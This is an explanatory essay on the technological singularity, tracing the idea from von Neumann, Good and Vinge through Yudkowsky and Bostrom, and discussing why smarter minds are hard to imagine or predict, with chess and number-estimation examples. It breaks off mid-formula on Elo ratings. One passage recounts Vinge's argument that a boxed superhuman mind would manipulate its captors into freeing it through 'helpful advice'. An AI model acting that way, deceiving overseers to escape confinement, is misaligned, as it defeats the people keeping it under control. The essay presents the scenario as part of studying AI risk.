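# The Singularity as a Concept: Why Superhuman Intelligence Is Hard to Picture, and the Comparison with Infinity

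## What is meant by the singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical future point at which minds more capable than human ones emerge and begin to drive events. This sense of the word comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who held that people living before that point cannot foresee what comes after it. Inventions and decisions would then come from minds that no human can match, so forecasts based on human behavior would stop working. Other writers use the word for accelerating technical progress in general, or for a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, so people who argue about the singularity are often arguing about different things.

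Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of task, whether or not the mind is conscious. A program that plays excellent chess and can do nothing else has little of it. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wilks (2019), who is sceptical of the book, notes that Bostrom concedes his preliminary definition is vague. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* goes further, objecting that Bostrom hardly discusses what intelligence is and relies on three quite different conceptions of it. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to place all minds on a single scale, but less serious for arguments that only need to compare a mind that reliably succeeds with one that fails.

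### Von Neumann's remark

An early version of the idea appears in a memorial that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on computing machines. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled him worrying that future generations might stop valuing abstract science because entirely different things might occupy people's minds. Ulam also described a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

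That sentence is all Ulam records of the remark, and it does not mention thinking machines. It is his paraphrase of an undated conversation, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Both would have known its technical meaning. Near an essential singularity, a mathematical function does not settle towards any value. On the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from his knowledge of ancient history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics is a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The method cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. Ulam may not have intended the link, but it fits the remark well, as a worry about the point where extrapolation from the past stops working.

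### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician, brought machines into the idea. Stafforini quotes a 1959 lecture at IBM in which Good described a sufficiently good machine that starts designing a better one, leading to an "explosion". Good thought the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

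A few years later, Good (1962) spelled out the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on the human form, so he reasoned that most of the work comes before the lizard. Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense and, for a little more money, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive", Good meant only that science would then advance far faster than it ever had. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely.

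The famous version came next, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

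Good spent only about four of his paper's nearly sixty pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the rest concerns meaning, memory and a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, because he thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of human thought, or of both. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought his theory would partly explain how it worked. He declined to say anything about its successors because ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he also concluded that society would change "in an unimaginable way". Good therefore already had the idea that people cannot see past the arrival of ultraintelligent machines, but he mentioned it only in passing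 and did not develop it.

### Vinge's singularity

Vinge built on this idea. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, things would soon be very different, and that the result would be in some sense unknowable because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans.

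In January 1983 Vinge put this into a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the image that stuck, he wrote that when humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, and people will no longer be able to understand the world. As evidence, he said that his fellow science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he said, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

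Vinge gave the full statement of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented that March at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He would be surprised, he wrote, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware.

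Vinge uses an analogy with evolution to argue for what would follow. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can test each variation in the world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations much faster again would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals. They would also create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge defines the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had met it early, as an "opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations placed it in the near future.

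Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, because any government that forbade the research would give a rival the advantage. He also took seriously the possibility that it might not happen, and in 1993 he pictured hardware levelling off because nobody could automate its design. In 2003 notes published with the essay's reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he judged that he had missed the strongest objection, that people might have all the computing power they needed and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He still kept his predicted dates, which extend to 2030.

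### Faster minds and better minds

The essay also contains a distinction that much of the later writing about superintelligence ignores. Vinge introduced it while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home, with only a narrow channel to captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the captors would give the prisoner about nineteen thousand years of thought, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called a mind that is human-like but faster *weak superhumanity*.

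*Strong superhumanity* is a mind that is better in kind. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, and offered a comparison instead. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He added that this might change if someone had cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, so the obstacle he had in mind is the way the mind works.

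A person with a record of a weakly superhuman mind's thoughts could follow them one at a time, but nobody has the nineteen thousand years it would take. A person might be unable to follow a strongly superhuman mind's thoughts, however patient they were. Vinge observed that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, but he believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity come from thinking about the strong kind. He thought such guesses were possible despite the opaque wall.

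The distinction also separates Vinge from von Neumann, whom he quotes as a forerunner. Vinge reads von Neumann as describing normal progress that becomes too fast and too complex to follow. Vinge wrote that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Ulam's sentence is too short to prove this reading of von Neumann, but nothing in it suggests otherwise. Slower progress or more people studying it might let humans keep up in von Neumann's version, but slowing down would not remove the difference between minds that causes the difficulty in Vinge's.

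### One word for several claims

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted its users into three schools. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one. He named the second school after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that no signal from inside can cross.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he lists |
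|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date future inventions with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the present | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
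| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends today's curve of computing power to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. The strong event-horizon claim rules out this forecast, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind smarter than his own. The strong explosion claim implies that the forecast is too slow, because progress would no longer run at the speed of human brains. These two claims are also in tension with each other, since a rapid climb to superintelligence is a prediction about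 what happens after smarter minds arrive.

Yudkowsky correctly took the event horizon to be the original meaning, but usage has since drifted. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of Good's argument, reports that people now often use the word for the intelligence explosion itself. Vinge also softened his own claim. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) justified the word by saying that in mathematics a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and that in physics what lies beyond one is less knowable than what came before. "Less knowable" is a much weaker claim than "impenetrable" or the absolute unpredictability in Yudkowsky's table.

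In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom distinguished three claims that one person might hold together, whereas Yudkowsky would later sort people into groups. The first claim is that superintelligence will arrive. The second, which he called verticality, is that change will become so fast that a graph of progress looks almost like a vertical line. The third is unpredictability. Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, people should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about it. He thought this was purely a question about words, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

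Von Neumann's remark combines fast change with unpredictability but does not mention superintelligence. Good describes superintelligence and fast change, and mentions unpredictability only in passing. Vinge includes all three. However, his 2003 notes allow for a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or even more than a century, which suggests that speed mattered less to him than the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

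Bostrom doubted the third claim, unpredictability, and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition. He took it to mean that people cannot know what the world will be like after superintelligence, which is a much stronger claim than that they know little about it. He pointed out that anyone who really believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell which present actions would help.

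### Imagining, predicting and understanding

"Unpredictability" is too coarse a word for what people supposedly cannot do, because it covers three different failures. The science-fiction writers at Vinge's opaque wall failed to *imagine* the world after superintelligence concretely enough to write specific stories about it. The strong event-horizon claim is that people cannot *predict* what a better mind will do, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue. Vinge's sped-up dog fails to *understand*. It could learn to the minute when the newspaper arrives each morning, and watch its owner read it for a thousand years, without grasping what reading is.

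A person can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. Someone who throws a die understands it and can picture all six results, but cannot predict which will come up. Physicists calculate correctly in ten-dimensional spaces they cannot picture. So even if people cannot predict a smarter mind's next move, they might understand it once they see it, and a writer who cannot picture the world after superintelligence might still say something true about it.

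## Why is a smarter mind so hard to imagine?

Vinge ran into this problem as a young writer, long before he wrote about a singularity. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) dates his story "Bookworm, Run!" to 1962, when he was a senior in high school. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, its hero is a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons. Experimenters have surgically raised his intelligence to a human level and given him a wireless link to a computer. *Analog* published the story in 1966. The natural sequel was a story about the first human to receive the same treatment.

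Vinge never wrote that sequel about an amplified human. He once tried something similar, but John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned it down. *Vinge's Law*, a web page on the difficulty of writing such characters, reproduces Vinge's account of Campbell's letter, which began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Although the technology is much the same for a chimpanzee and a human, Vinge can supply the thoughts of Norman, the chimpanzee, because Norman rises only to roughly Vinge's own level, while an amplified human would exceed it.

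Here, imagining a mind means picturing its thoughts or experiences in concrete detail, as a novelist does for a character. Describing the mind from outside, or saying what it is likely to achieve, is much easier.

### Writing a character smarter than the author

Yudkowsky rephrased Campbell's point as a rule, which *Vinge's Law* states as "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." An author can tell readers that a character is brilliant. But if the story shows the character's reasoning, the author has to produce it, and an author who could do that reliably would already be as smart as the character. The same reasoning supports Vinge's Principle, which concerns predicting a smarter mind's exact moves.

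The rule is not absolute, because people can recognise many good ideas they could not have come up with. Yudkowsky (1996), in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Singularity-worship*, defined smartness partly by what a mind can invent and partly by what it can comprehend. He compared this distinction to the one computer scientists draw between problems a machine can solve quickly (P) and problems whose solutions it can check quickly (NP). A novelist who plays chess badly can give a character the moves of a real grandmaster's game and, with a good commentary, understand why they were strong. Historians write well about Newton without being able to do what he did. Both rely on a record of work a smarter mind has already done, and nobody has such a record for a mind beyond all humans.

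Authors also have more time than their characters. According to *Vinge's Law*, the science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Three months of eight-hour working days is about 1.7 million seconds, so if the character takes two seconds, the author has imitated a mind running nearly a million times faster, roughly the speed of the prisoner in Vinge's argument about confinement. But extra time only lets an author imitate weak superhumanity, which is a human-level mind running faster. Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write. Vinge's sped-up dog suggests why, since running a dog's mind faster may not give it human insight.

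Yudkowsky lists other ways to cheat. An author can plant what a character needs to solve a problem in earlier chapters, then have the character appear to improvise. An author can also pick only puzzles the character can solve, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works, even though many such plans would fail in real life. Yudkowsky thinks these tricks let authors get somewhat more intelligence out than they put in, but that "You cannot get something for nothing".

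An author can also show results and leave out the reasoning. Arthur Conan Doyle knew who had committed the crime before Sherlock Holmes began to investigate, and a novelist can report that a chess champion won without describing any moves. This convinces readers that the character is superior, but they learn nothing about how the character thinks.

Vinge drew a more drastic lesson from Campbell's letter, that writers should keep supermen offstage. Failing that, a writer could show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell had done in a story of his own. Vinge added that they could be senile, an idea he thought an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had used well. In each case the writer only has to portray a mind of about human ability. By 2003, Vinge thought one could classify space adventure stories by how their writers dealt with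 superhuman machines. He said writers had "a bag of tricks" for denying that such machines were possible or for keeping them at a distance from the plot.

Vinge's own best-known trick was to change the laws of nature. In the novels that begin with *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the galaxy is divided into "Zones of Thought", and the maximum possible intelligence decreases towards the centre. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he called the zones "a magical assumption" and said they were his attempt to get around the limits that the singularity imposes on science-fiction writers. Superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost zone. In the next zone, ships can still travel faster than light, so Vinge could write an interstellar adventure with characters whom he and his readers could understand. Further in, faster-than-light travel is impossible, and in the Unthinking Depths, so is human-level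 intelligence. Superhuman minds still drive the plot, but readers mostly see their effects on others. One of them, the Blight, destroys civilisations, and another deals with the human characters through a man it has rebuilt.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem made a superior mind the speaker of "Golem XIV", published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981. The book consists of lectures by an American military computer that has lost interest in strategy and talks to scholars instead. Golem tells its audience that it has to narrow itself to speak to them, and eventually it stops speaking. An even more advanced machine, Honest Annie, does not talk to people at all. Because Golem simplifies what it says, Lem has a reason for everything on the page to be within human reach. In one lecture Golem argues that organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, which was a striking idea in 1973 but still one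 that a human being had thought of.

Vinge told Lightspeed that *Accelerando*, a Charles Stross novel that runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s, was the most courageous attempt to go through the singularity. But he said that by the time the story reaches the 2070s, Stross no longer seriously claimed that the real thing would be like his description. This suggests that readers who feel they have met a superior mind in a novel have met a human mind with more time, better luck or a plausible reason to hold back, though it doesn't prove that a superior mind is beyond all human thought.

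### Reasoning about what nobody can picture

Vinge told the magazine Reason that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The comparison overstates the case in one respect, because people can define a superintelligence, argue about it and draw conclusions from the definition, while a flatworm cannot even suspect that opera exists.

René Descartes explained how reasoning can go further than imagination in the Sixth of his *Meditations* (1641). When he thinks of a triangle, he wrote, he understands that it has three sides and also sees them in his mind. He understands just as well that a chiliagon is a figure with a thousand sides, but he cannot see those sides. He may get a confused image of some many-sided shape, but that image would serve equally well for a figure with ten thousand sides, and it does not help him work out what distinguishes a chiliagon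 from other many-sided figures.

We can reason precisely about a chiliagon, a polygon with 1,000 sides, even though we can't picture one clearly. The angles of a polygon with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, so those of a chiliagon add up to 179,640 degrees, and each angle of a regular one is 179.64 degrees. The formula for the number of diagonals, *n*(*n* − 3)/2, gives 498,500. A drawing would hardly help, because the outline of a regular chiliagon a metre across is always within about three thousandths of a millimetre of a true circle.

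Mental pictures of superior minds have the same defect as Descartes' confused image. Someone who tries to picture a mind slightly smarter than the best humans, and then one enormously smarter, will probably picture much the same thing both times, perhaps a calm person who answers quickly. Since the image doesn't show the difference, its vagueness should not count as evidence that the difference is small.

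The comparison also overstates what people know about such minds. The definition of a regular chiliagon fixes all its proportions, so Descartes could have calculated any of them. Nobody has a comparable definition of a superior mind. The usual one implies that such a mind would design better machines than people can, as Good's argument requires, but it doesn't specify how.

Part of what people cannot imagine about a different kind of mind is what having it feels like. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed this problem in his 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". Bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and sensing the echoes, and Nagel assumed that having this sense feels like something to the bat. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth and hanging upside down all day. Nagel argued that this only shows what it would be like for a human to behave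 like a bat, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Imagination builds on a person's own experiences, and those don't include sensing the world as a bat does.

A bat is no smarter than a person, so Nagel's difficulty comes from difference alone. Biologists understand a lot about how bats hunt and can predict much of what they do, even though they cannot imagine what sonar feels like. People might also be unable to imagine the experiences of superintelligent minds, if such minds have any, but this would not stop anyone from understanding what the minds did. Nagel also allowed that imagining a bat's experience might be easier than he supposed. Some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to extend it to a rough idea of a bat's sonar.

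Yudkowsky tried this kind of extension for intelligence. In his November 1996 post *Sites*, he announced a web page that would drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". Two weeks later, in the post that defined smartness, he described how such a being might work. Anything people can now understand with effort would look obvious to it in hindsight, and anything they can now invent would be obvious to it from the start. It would take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. The description extends a familiar experience, seeing a scene at a glance. It helps explain how such a mind would differ from a human one, but a reader who understands it fully still cannot imagine the experience of seeing all of physics at once.

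### From the village idiot to Einstein

People may also misjudge how much smarter than humans a superior mind would be. In a 2008 paper on artificial intelligence and global risk, Yudkowsky argued that people picture intelligence as a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because nearly all the minds they compare are human. He thought that on a scale covering every possible mind, those two would be almost the same point, with mice and chimpanzees some way below and a great deal of room above. Someone using the everyday scale imagines a superintelligence as only slightly smarter than Einstein.

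Yudkowsky argued from evolution that human intelligence spans a narrow range. A complex organ depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Reshuffling would keep breaking up the set unless almost everyone carried those genes. All healthy humans should therefore have the same basic mental machinery, with comparatively minor differences between them. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine rising steadily through the levels of a mouse and a chimpanzee would seem stupid the whole way, because it could not hold a conversation. It might then pass from below the dullest human to above Einstein in a very short time.

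The biological argument makes it plausible that people are built alike, but it does not settle how much their achievements differ. A few mathematicians prove hundreds of new theorems, while most people never prove one. Small differences between similar brains can evidently produce large differences in achievement. Chess also counts against the idea that machines will pass quickly through the human range. Programs played like modest amateurs in the late 1960s and did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Whether the human range is narrow therefore depends on what one measures, and Yudkowsky's picture does not specify a measure.

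A deeper objection is that intelligence is a collection of abilities rather than a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so it is fairly natural to rank humans from lower to higher. Other kinds of mind need not follow this pattern. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division but can do only arithmetic. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was better than university students at remembering where numerals had briefly flashed on a screen, though critics replied that he had practised far more than the students. If a mind can be strong in one ability and weak in another, there may be no fact about how much more intelligent Einstein was than a mouse.

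This objection weakens claims about how far apart minds are more than claims about which mind is smarter. A mind that did better than every human at every task would be superior even without a single scale of intelligence, just as a box that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger however one weighs the three dimensions. But the claim that "the gap above Einstein is far larger than the gap below him" requires a common unit, and nobody has supplied one. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports only the caution that familiar comparisons between people are a poor guide to imagining minds that are not human.

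### How people misjudge large numbers

Psychologists have measured a failure of this kind with numbers, where a correct answer exists. David Landy, a psychologist at Indiana University, and his colleagues gave people a line running from one thousand to one billion and asked them to place various numbers on it. One million belongs 0.1% of the way along, or one millimetre from the start of a metre-long line. About half the participants in their 2013 study did well. But according to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, about 35% of participants treated million, billion and trillion as equally spaced, and put one million near the middle of the line, where 500 million belongs.

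Someone might put a million in the middle for either of two reasons. They might be using a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, or they might be treating "thousand, million, billion" as evenly spaced steps, like one, two, three. Other numbers tell these apart, as a little arithmetic shows:

| Number | Correct position | Position with evenly spaced number words | Position on a logarithmic scale |
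|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 50.5% | 67% |
| 500 million | 50% | 75% | 95% |

Landy's inaccurate participants behaved as in the third column. They knew the order of words like "million" and "billion" but badly misjudged the distances between them. They spaced numbers correctly within the millions, and Nautilus reports that they had no trouble comparing 2 million with 800 million. Yet many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical.

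The samples in 2013 were small, and the later evidence is mixed. Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar (2016), in *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found jumps at the boundaries between number words in most or all participants, including accurate ones. Accurate participants exaggerated the contrasts within a category, while inaccurate participants' estimates drifted towards its centre. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students missed by an average of 22.87 millimetres on the billion scale and 11.73 on the million scale, and practice with feedback reduced the billion-scale error to about the size of the million-scale error. But *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* reports no loss of accuracy on lines that reached 100 million, perhaps because participants mentally crossed out the zeros.

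People also underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew by a constant factor at each step and asked them to continue the series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) gives Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula for such guesses. If a quantity starts at κ and grows at a rate ρ, its true size after *t* steps is κ(1 + ρ)ᵗ, but people answer as if it were ακ(1 + ρ)ᵝᵗ. Here β is at most 1 and shrinks the exponent, while α is at least 1 and partly compensates.

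Schonger and Sele ran an experiment in March 2020 with 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or mathematics. The students read that 974 people in a country had caught a disease and estimated how many would have it in 30 days. The correct answer was about a million. Of those who read that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% guessed too low, and their median answer was 15,000. With α set to 1, that answer corresponds to a β of about 0.39, as if the disease were growing by 9.5% a day. Adding 26% of the original 974 each day gives only about 8,600, so the median student did allow for some compounding, although people often describe this error as thinking in straight lines.

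Students who read that cases doubled every three days did much better on effectively the same question. Their median answer was 256,000, about what eight doublings would give when the correct number was ten, and 67% guessed too low. When cases doubled every eight days, their median answer of 15,000 was slightly above the correct figure of about 13,000. Awareness of the problem did not prevent these errors, as most students in both groups said that other participants would underestimate the growth.

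*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found the same bias among Americans judging a real epidemic. Looking back over five days in March 2020, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. In another of the paper's studies, all participants learned that cases were doubling every three days and then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those told to work forward three days at a time gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed in one go. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that explaining exponential growth did not help, so the bias may be easier to correct when people work through the doublings or care about the answer.

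All of these experiments concern numbers. None asked participants to compare minds, and there would have been no way to score their answers. It is still reasonable to infer that people handle "human, genius, superintelligence" as some of them handle "thousand, million, billion", getting the order right but making up the distances. This inference is weakest where intelligence is not a quantity, because then there is no correct distance. It is strongest for forecasts that are already numerical, such as how fast computing power will grow. If that growth is exponential, people who guess by intuition will probably guess too low. The experiments cannot show that it will be exponential, since the researchers chose the growth rate in advance or took it from an epidemic already under way.

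## Why can people not predict exactly what a smarter mind will do?

Campbell's letter was about the thoughts of a superhuman character, but a similar argument applies to actions. This version is easier to make precise, because anyone can compare a predicted action with what happens. Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky helped found, calls the conclusion Vinge's Principle. Its article of that name states that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

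The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Suppose a mediocre player could predict Deep Blue's exact move in any chess position.

1. On each turn, the player asks what Deep Blue would do with the player's own pieces.
2. By assumption, the player's answer is always right.
3. The player makes that move, and so makes every move that Deep Blue would have made.
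4. The player therefore plays as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the assumption that the player is mediocre.

Deep Blue's programmers could not play chess at its level, so they could not have predicted its moves without help. Likewise, a machine that designed a smarter successor would be unable to predict its successor's actions without help.

Anyone who can predict all of Deep Blue's moves can play chess as well as Deep Blue, but playing that well may not be enough to predict them. Grandmasters of equal strength often surprise each other, because predicting a person's exact moves also requires knowing that person's habits and mistakes.

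The argument is also about predicting every move. A beginner may well guess Deep Blue's move when only one move saves its queen. A player could even guess most of Deep Blue's moves and still lose, because a few hard moves often decide a game.

### When the argument fails

Someone with a second copy of a chess program can usually predict the first copy's moves by running the second on the same positions. Arbital therefore limits its claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader objects in a comment under the article that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's exact move without a machine, by working through every step of its program with pen and paper. The reader concludes that people can do whatever Deep Blue does, only much more slowly.

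Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and had about three minutes for an average move, so it could examine about 36 billion positions per move. A person who spent one minute on each position would need about 68,000 years, without sleep, to examine that many.

In both cases, a person who can predict the moves can also play them. The person with the copy could use it to play as well as the original, and the person with the paper could do the same if the opponent were willing to wait. But either person may then no longer count as the weaker player, so Vinge's Principle needs stated limits on time and equipment. The principle applies to a mind that is human-like but faster only because of the limit on time.

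The principle also applies only where the observer does not already know the best play. Most adults can learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* accepts this exception for extremely simple, closed domains, because superhuman play is impossible there. But moves can still be unpredictable for other reasons. All nine opening squares in noughts and crosses lead to a draw with best play, so a perfect player could start on any of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random, so nobody can predict a perfect player's next move.

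Some chess endgames are simple enough for people to master. Strong amateurs can play a king and pawn against a lone king perfectly, and in many of these positions only one move wins, so they know which move any superhuman program will play. Computers have worked out best play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, but some of the wins they found take more than 500 moves, and no human could find all those moves without a computer or its tables. Whether people can predict the program's moves therefore depends on whether they know the perfect play themselves.

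People also fail to predict many things that are not smarter than they are, so unpredictability is poor evidence of intelligence. Forecasters cannot say exactly where it will rain three weeks from now, because tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. Equals can also be unpredictable to each other. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a result that even perfectly rational players cannot predict one another in games where they are unsure what their opponents stand to gain, because each player's decisions influence the other's behaviour.

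### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A smarter opponent is unpredictable in a different way from the weather, because an observer can still predict the result. As Deep Blue improves, a weak player becomes less sure of the program's next move but more sure of losing. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

To distinguish this unpredictability from ordinary randomness, Arbital describes a second player called RandomBlue. In every position, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, RandomBlue has a 30% chance of doing so. The observer's forecast for the next move is always the same for both players, yet the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

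Suppose Deep Blue wins a game in forty moves, and the observer had given each of those moves a probability of 30%. The chance that RandomBlue would have made all forty in the same positions is 0.3⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²¹. RandomBlue will therefore almost certainly play a different move from Deep Blue at some point, and whenever it does, its choice is based only on the observer's guesses. It might still win with other good moves, so 10⁻²¹ is not its chance of winning.

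Suppose an observer watching Deep Blue play chess sees three plausible moves, A, B and C, only one of which avoids defeat. The observer cannot work out which, and gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The observer is certain that Deep Blue will find the right move, but can give only a 50% chance that it will be A.

RandomBlue has a 50% chance of picking A, and A has a 50% chance of being right. Adding up the three possibilities gives its chance of picking the right move:

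0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

An observer who always played A would be right half the time. RandomBlue would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of surviving ten such positions and the observer about a 1 in 1,000 chance, while Deep Blue would certainly survive. RandomBlue is weaker than the observer whose guesses it uses because it often picks moves that the observer thought were probably wrong.

A surprising move by Deep Blue also means the opposite of one by RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays C, the observer learns that C was the right move, but if RandomBlue plays C, there is an 80% chance that it has blundered. Arbital explains this with each move's expected utility (EU), which here is Deep Blue's estimate of the chance of winning with that move. If Deep Blue plays a move *z*, it must have found that EU[*z*] > EU[*y*] for every other legal move *y*. Its choice is therefore evidence about how good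 the move is, while RandomBlue's choice only shows the result of a random draw.

An observer can consistently hold the same beliefs about every move and different beliefs about the game, because the observer cannot work out all the consequences of the rules. The rules of chess fully determine where a sequence of moves leads, but the observer still does not know which of the three moves works. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with the chess program Stockfish 17. The program effectively knows more of those consequences than a human opponent does, so when it makes a surprising move, the opponent learns something new about chess despite already knowing the rules.

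### Putting a number on who will win

Predicting single moves can be useless for telling good players apart. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined guessing the next move of Kasparov and then of "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. He was too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so he could only guess the best move he could find, and both guesses would be the same. In believing that Kasparov was better, he was predicting that Kasparov would probably win.

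Chess players express such predictions with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's opponent is rated *d* points higher, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

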